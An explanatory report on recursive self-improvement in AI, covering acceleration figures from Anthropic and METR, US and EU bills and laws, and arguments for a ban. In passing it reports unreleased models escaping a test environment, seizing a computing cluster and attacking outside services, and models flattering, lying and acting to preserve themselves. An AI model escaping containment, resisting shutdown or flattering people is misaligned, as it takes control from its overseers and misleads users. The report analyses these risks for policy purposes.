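# Enforcing a Legal Ban on Recursive Self-Improvement in AI, and What Norms Could Do Instead

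## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has gone

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. In 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed banning or pausing advanced AI, and some of them specifically named self-improvement. The same year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a legal limit on the speed of RSI. Whether anyone could enforce such rules depends a good deal on what RSI is and how much of it is already happening.

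In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and so on. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument is coherent, but it starts from a machine already far beyond people, so it doesn't cover a loop in which people and machines share the work. It also assumes that better machines don't get harder and harder to design. Neither gap mattered much while nobody could attempt recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that parts of the loop are now routine engineering.

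### One turn of the loop

A model, such as Anthropic's Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A model on its own takes an input, gives an output and stops. It becomes an agent when a programmer puts it in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a terminal, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible (prompts, memory, tools and control code). Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public has access to it.

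Each cycle of the loop begins with an idea about what to try, which still comes mostly from people. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude remains far behind skilled people at choosing goals. It also describes a narrower test, of choosing the next step. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off on a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The rise over those five months is more informative than the 64% itself. Anthropic concedes that the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, because its staff had picked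 moments where the human's choice left room for improvement.

The next area is code, where agents do most of the work. An engineer describes the goal, an agent writes and runs the code, an automated reviewer looks for bugs, and the engineer directs and checks the work. In a video for investors, transcribed by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, an Anthropic co-founder says that Claude Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days with almost no human help, and that earlier moves of that kind took dozens of engineers months. The video was a pitch for shares, so it seems fair to discount the claim somewhat.

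How well AI does at experiments depends on who sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In a more open project, Anthropic had AI agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

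Then the company commits its chips to a large training run. Management decides when to start. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Agents help keep runs going. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, by Anthropic's account, instead of the usual two or three days. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, endorsed many of the conclusions of an outside assessment and summarized one of them as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

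The developer then has to evaluate whether the new model is better. Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by who does this evaluation. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic test provides the feedback, while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Most of the published research falls into the second group, because self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where none can.

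Finally, the company gives the new model to its own staff, often well before the public sees it, and the loop starts again with better agents at every step. Outsiders can see almost none of this part of the loop. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison reproduces. Most of the increase came after late July. He guesses that researchers had just got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

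### Three different things under one name

People use "self-improving AI" for at least three activities, and a rule that suits one of them may be absurd for another.

An agent can improve itself by editing its own prompts, memory or tools. Its weights stay the same, and the gain is stored in files that anyone with access can read. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside test "bounded self-refinement", and nearly all the papers in their survey study it. One known limit is that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse.

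AI can also speed up the people who build the next model. This is assisted RSI, as in the loop described above. It produces new weights sooner, but people choose the direction and can stop the process. AI research automation, the share of development work that AI systems do, measures how far this has gone.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that an AI system builds its successor with little or no human involvement. Amodei said on November 30, 2026, that models can't yet do this without human intervention but could "in the near future", according to The Straits Times.

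The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) has more than one meaning. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Willison uses it for AI systems helping to train their successors. Mikhail Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, uses it more broadly still. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), he treats RSI as a property of the whole research operation, including people and computers. RSI hasn't started by Anthropic's definition, but by the other two it is well under way, and banning it would affect the daily work of every large AI developer.

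### The figures, and what each one counts

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't show who decided what the code was for. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

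Writing eight times as much code may speed up research by much less than eight times. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and agents cut that time to nothing, the researcher works only twice as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa, 2026) concludes that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output at Anthropic under every standard economic model he tried. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

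Staff estimates run higher. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees gave a median estimate that their output was about 4 times what it would be without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, the figure from informal Slack polls was 12 times for the newest internal model. (The Indian Express reports this as the average answer, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports it as the top of the range.) METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also found problems with the sample size and framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report.

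In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

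All of these numbers are self-reported. The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

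AI did not necessarily cause all of the doubling in pace. METR tentatively estimated that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. One rival explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had already found acceleration on three of four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and attributed it to these models. But they first appeared in late 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so they are a poor explanation for a further speed-up that started a year later.

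*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae adds two of METR's own reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

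Some of these figures seem to conflict but don't. Claude can write 80% of the code and "lead" a quarter of the research while progress only doubles, because these figures measure different things, and METR heard from staff that the speed-up comes mainly from assistance and much less from autonomous work. Accounts of the size of the speed-up do conflict, however. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called more than two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

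### When the loop sustains itself

A company can go twice as fast and stay there, or each gain can bring on a larger one. Burtsev offers a test for telling these apart, in the form of a ratio:

R = (χ × a) / σ

The term *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. The term χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that reaches the next model after review, experiments and training. The term σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes after the same small gain, a factor Good left out. Improvements compound from one round to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

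In an invented example, a step up in capability could raise research productivity by 30%, but half of that boost is lost because people can't review the agents' output fast enough. The same step makes further progress 20% harder. R is then 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75, and the gains fade. If the company speeds up its reviewing so that 80% of the boost survives, without changing the model, R becomes 0.24 / 0.20, or 1.2, and the gains compound.

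By Burtsev's account, Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition from economic elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. Their condition also puts the start of self-sustaining acceleration at 1. Burtsev's model shows what would follow from certain assumptions and makes no forecast, and he says that current evaluations don't yet identify how an improvement in AI research ability affects the productivity of later research. So METR's factor of two doesn't establish whether R is above or below 1 at Anthropic. More chips and staff can produce fast progress even when R is below 1, and when R is just above 1, the compounding is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress. R can also exceed 1 for the industry as a whole while being below 1 at every company, if improvements spread between them.

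A value above 1 also need not last. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) consider the extreme case, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. They expect frictions to slow this growth into an S-curve well before it runs away, but write that nobody knows at what point the frictions set in. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

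This is awkward for legislators because a law needs to specify an event, preferably one with a date, so that a court can decide whether a company did it. The share of code that Claude writes went from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months, and nobody has identified a day on which assistance turned into self-improvement. If Burtsev is right, the moment that matters most could pass without any visible change in the pace. A regulator could still set a threshold, as regulators do with speed limits, but it would then have to determine whether a company had crossed it, and so far even people with the internal data disagree about that. Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low,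 but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

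## Bills and existing laws that bear on self-improving AI

No law in force in the United States or the European Union forbids a company from letting AI systems build their successors. In 2026 members of Congress proposed two bans that would cover the practice. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced one in September. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the other the same month but doesn't seem to have introduced it. Several less ambitious bills would have the government test for AI research automation or require developers to report on it, and some existing laws affect the practice indirectly. The United Kingdom's proposed Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has not become law either.

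### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither bill has become law.

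The bill has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part bans artificial superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar defined this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They had narrowed the definition by the time they formally introduced the bill. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording might have covered products already on sale, since current models match people at many tasks. The release is only a summary, though, so the phrase about easy modification may still be in the bill.

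The ban applies to developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it was built. A company could therefore go through several rounds of full RSI without breaking this part of the law until one of the resulting systems had the banned capabilities.

Another clause comes closer to addressing self-improvement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. In the press release, Casar says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

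The two phrases describe different activities. An agent that rewrites its own prompts arguably modifies its own functions, while Claude helps develop new AI when Anthropic's staff use it to train its successor. Casar's words "instead of humans" fit full RSI but probably don't cover assisted RSI. The Standard's description is broader than either: the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which a good coding agent plausibly could.

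The temporary part is a pause on advanced AI, and it would probably do more to interrupt self-improvement than the permanent ban. According to The Standard, the pause generally covers any system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and the head of a new federal department would adjust the threshold every year. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold in about twelve days. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly twice the threshold, so today's frontier models are presumably well above it.

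During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) This would interrupt self-improvement at the training run. Researchers could presumably still use released models to write code, design experiments and train small models below the threshold, but they couldn't turn what they learned into a new frontier model. The pause would apply whether people or AI systems had done the research, so a court wouldn't have to work out who did what. But it would also stop progress that has nothing to do with self-improvement. Read literally, it would even stop a company from fine-tuning a released model to fix a safety fault, unless the text includes an exception.

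The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The president nominates the head of a cabinet department and the Senate confirms the choice, so either could prolong the pause by leaving the post empty.

After the pause, companies would effectively need a licence. According to Roll Call, they would submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. Tom's Guide adds that companies would need authorization to develop or distribute qualifying models, and that the department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. The sponsors also want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting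 shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

It is less clear how much of this would apply to internal deployment. The approval that Roll Call describes comes before *public* deployment, but the self-improvement loop needs only internal deployment. A model in internal use would still need authorization at the development stage, and the department could monitor it. But if the rules did not count internal use as deployment, the company could use a new model to develop its successor while the department was still deciding whether to approve the new model's public release.

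Some individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorization to operate. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work with the State Department on this.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's proposal addresses RSI more directly, but there is much less of it to examine. He gave a summary to the broadcaster CNBC, which reported on it on September 28. Stan (2026) notes in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that her outlet, The Next Web, had not seen the bill.

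By her account, it would ban models that recursively self-improve or that independently alter their basic goals or the controls used to contain them and shut them down. Developers could resume such work only after the government had put safeguards in place and an agency had approved it. This is closer to a licensing requirement than a permanent ban. The Sanders–Casar pause ends for everyone once the department is staffed and its rules are in place, whereas Khanna's agency would also have to approve self-improvement before it resumed.

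Khanna hasn't published a definition of recursive self-improvement, and press accounts differ on whether the ban would apply to a model's capabilities or only its conduct, which would matter a lot in court. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a ban on AI that is *capable* of improving itself and modifying its objectives without human input. Stan describes a ban on models that actually do either. A company could break the first version by owning a model it had never used in this way, but would break the second only by letting the model do it. Neither account makes clear whether the ban would cover the assisted kind of RSI that AI companies already practise. The phrase "without human input" suggests that it wouldn't, in which case a company might comply by having an employee approve each step.

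The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models, audit them, and set standards for test environments, air gaps (physical separation from outside networks) and kill switches. It would also regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

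Licensing the training run is probably the most enforceable part of this. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks and, unlike self-improvement, it has a definite start.

Khanna told CNBC that he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on what AI executives asked for. As far as public reports show, he had not published the bill's text by early December. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that on December 4 he told a shadow hearing (one the minority party holds without the powers of a formal committee hearing) that a treaty with China should include "a global pause on RSI". He explained RSI only as "self-improving AI".

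### Bills that would measure it

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) has the most careful statutory language about automating AI research, but it wouldn't forbid any of that automation. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill in August. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites an August 29 press release about it. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as introduced.

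The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already signs agreements with developers that let it evaluate their models before release. Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), the institute's director could sign such an agreement with a frontier developer only if it included two requirements. The developer would have to disclose, on request, how far AI systems had carried out or assisted the research behind the model, and the evaluation would have to test the model's ability to do AI research autonomously.

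The text gives examples of what the director could ask for: any metric of AI use that the company keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate. The estimate is probably the most useful of these. Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged code doesn't distinguish code that an engineer checked from code that nobody read. Separating the two would give a better idea of how close a company was to full RSI.

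The requirement is weak because it binds the director, so a developer that signs no agreement would have no obligations under it. The text also contains no penalties. The new condition might even make some companies less willing to sign. The public might not learn anything either, because the disclosures would go to the director and the text doesn't require anyone to publish them.

Still, the bill deals with a real problem. Rep. George Whitesides' office argues in its press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the government has no reliable way to track how fast these internal capabilities are growing. A regulator that couldn't measure AI research automation would struggle to enforce a ban on it, so a bill like this could come before a ban or be useful without one.

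Other bills deal with self-improvement as part of a larger subject:

- Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. As Cybersecurity Dive describes it, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks, and licensed private auditors would check their compliance. The pair later introduced the audit and transparency provisions separately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
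- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. They would also have to report incidents and preserve the records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.
- S. 2938, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would require a federal oversight plan that covers "automated AI development capabilities". Its text, which Congress.wiki reproduces, counts as a developer anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system.

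A company could comply with the audit and kill-switch bills while handing all its research to AI agents. An auditor would check whether the company had done what it said it would do. A working kill switch would let people stop the self-improvement loop, but nobody would have to use it.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American statute that bears most directly on self-improving AI because it covers a developer's internal use of its own models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that addresses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's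 Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

None of these duties applies to automating AI research as such. The act covers such automation only so far as it adds to a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company itself assesses whether it does. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks the framework it wrote for itself, but a framework that allows agents to do all the research would be lawful if the developer published and followed it.

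New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It follows the California model but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature removed that prohibition in later amendments, leaving disclosure requirements.

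Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one frontier developer's policy blueprint, groups it with the California and New York acts as "recent and pending state laws". The blueprint proposes that Congress write these laws into federal law and then override the state versions. It would also make CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. The plan would apply reporting rules nationwide, but it could also prevent a state from going further and banning recursive self-improvement.

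The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, the same number as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Reaching it would mean stopping under the American bill, but under the AI Act it creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model that a company kept entirely for its own research might therefore fall outside these duties, though the boundary is open to argument.

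The EU's code of practice for such models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, goes further. It lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, and it names self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of that risk. Signatories also commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is the nearest thing to a conditional prohibition in any of these regimes. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision, and the code sets no limit on the degree of automation.

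Suppose a large developer in California decided to have agents choose the experiments, write the code and launch the training run for its next frontier model, with no human reviewing any of it. Under SB 53, it might have to revise its framework, publish the change with its reasons within 30 days, and discuss the risk in its next summary to the state, but it could then go ahead. If it had signed the European code and planned to sell the model in Europe, it would first have to conclude that the risk of losing control was acceptable. The Sanders–Casar pause would make the training run illegal whether people or agents had done the research. Khanna's ban would presumably forbid developing a model this way, even one much smaller than frontier models.

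### After the midterm elections

Neither ban had much chance in the Congress sitting in 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any safeguards would be "voluntary", Common Dreams reports. President Donald Trump told reporters that AI companies would be "policing each other", and his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard. Both the Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's plan depend on licensing. A statute would override the order, but Trump could veto the bill.

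Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026 (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*). The next day, *US midterm election results 2026* (The Indian Express, 2026) listed 54 Senate seats for Democrats and their independent allies, with two races uncalled, and at least 228 House seats, with 68 uncalled. The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of S. 5493, H.R. 10538 and H.R. 10180 will have to reintroduce them and may change the text.

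Some Democrats want to move quickly. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda on "day 1". On November 30, Casar responded to Amodei's proposal for a speed limit on RSI by repeating his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who made a proposal on advanced AI during his campaign, may join the new Senate. The Indian Express listed him as the projected winner, but Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) still treated his victory as unconfirmed.

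But the sponsors are short of votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats would have only 56 even if they won both uncalled races. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. A ban would need many Republican votes, and it might not get every Democratic one. Even some groups that share the sponsors' worries have withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Khanna conceded in December that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon with Trump in office.

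The monitoring and audit bills are more likely to pass because they have sponsors from both parties and don't require a company to stop anything. They would still need Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority.

Congressional investigations need neither. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) notes that Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, and their committee chairs will also be able to subpoena companies. From January, a committee could demand the internal data on AI research automation that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, or ask OpenAI how much of its research now runs without human review. A company could resist or negotiate over trade secrets, and getting the figures wouldn't slow any company's research. But sponsors of the next version of a ban could then use evidence that the 2026 sponsors didn't have.

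## Arguments for and against forbidding it by law

Even if a ban had enough votes to pass and inspectors could catch every breach, that wouldn't mean Congress should pass it. Some people who take the dangers of RSI seriously oppose a ban, and others stop short of calling for one.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, wants a ban on *fully autonomous* recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to BOL News. The ban would stop any AI system from developing a more capable successor by itself if that could put it beyond meaningful human oversight. It would presumably still allow assisted RSI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, a statement for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) calls for immediate limits.

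### Oversight and inherited errors

The first argument for a ban is that AI development could become too fast for people to oversee. People can still check much of what AI agents do for a developer, but reviewers see less of the work as agents take over more steps and each round of development gets shorter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, already finds AI increasingly hard for people to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, worries that models could improve much faster than the systems companies use to monitor them. Even at the present pace, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers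 share models.

A law could require a person to approve each step, but that approval may be a weak check. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the problem to bail hearings, where an opaque program labels a defendant "high-risk" and the judge must decide whether to overrule it. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, an engineer is unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment of an even more capable one.

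Another argument for a ban is that each generation of AI may pass its faults to the next. Bengio's post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 11, 2026) offers hypotheses about where these faults come from. Developers first train a model to imitate writing by people who had goals of their own. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely through trial and error. The finished model acts as if it were pursuing whatever earned rewards, which may not be what its developers wanted. For example, rewarding human approval produces flattery, because people often approve of answers that tell them what they want to hear. A model may also act to preserve itself, even though nobody trained it to, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

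This model might then design the training for its successor. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), points out that developers might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, the AI could be quite different from the original. If each generation had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of passing on its developers' aims intact, the chance that ten in a row would do so is about 60%. This assumes that nobody notices and corrects a fault between generations, and full autonomy would remove the people best placed to do that.

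### Conitzer's argument

A November paper by Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, contains a good deal that supporters of a ban could use, though it doesn't call for a statute.

He starts by asking whether RSI is plausible. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, then improved the model when he asked. The result was poor, largely, he thinks, because the training was small in scale. He takes the experiment as evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps RSI requires, but not that it can come up with radically new ideas.

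Next he asks what a successful process would produce, and finds that nobody seems to know. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that filled a spreadsheet with conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, and others wanted a deep understanding of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what is good for people). Another condition was that the AI not take over most of the universe with space probes.

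Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. RSI might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. It might produce AI that runs factories and robots by itself but reasons in terms people can follow. Or it might produce AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp, in which case asking people for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help with the first outcome but do very little about the last.

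Many people in the industry hope to get around this by having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer objects that people would still have to align the AI that does the research, and that this would be their last alignment work. He doubts they can do it well without understanding the scenarios they are trying to prevent. He grants that automated alignment would be better than nothing if RSI is going ahead anyway.

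He concludes that nobody can claim RSI is safe while its risks are so poorly understood. This justifies a ban only if developers should have to show that an activity is safe before they start it. Governments demand this of drug companies but generally not of software companies. Whether to demand it of RSI developers is mostly a question of values, though the answer should depend on how bad the worst outcomes could be.

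Conitzer also examines the claim that a company that stopped alone would be worse off. In his model, two developers each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to that developer only, but causes expected damage *r* to both. If both start, the damage might double, or it might stay the same if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. The table shows one developer's result.

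| If both start, damage… | This developer… | Other developer starts | Other developer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| doubles | holds back | −r | 0 |
| stays the same | starts | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| stays the same | holds back | −r | 0 |

If the damage doubles when both developers start, starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r whatever the other does, so each will start if r is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is a loss when r is above 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both start even though both would have preferred that neither did. An enforced ban then makes both better off. If r is below 1/2, the ban leaves both worse off. If r is above 1, starting hurts even the developer that does it, so a ban should only be necessary for companies that have misjudged the risk.

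In the other case, suppose the damage stays the same but r is 3/2. If one developer holds back, the other does best to hold back too. If one goes ahead, the damage will happen anyway, so the other may as well collect the benefit. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to start, although starting leaves each with a loss of 1/2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer illustrates it with two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable, each lighting candles only because the other does.

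In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cheating even if it is sure its rival will comply, so the law needs penalties. In the stag hunt, a company that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. A law could create that trust, but so could any other credible commitment. Conitzer suspects the real situation is somewhere between his two assumptions.

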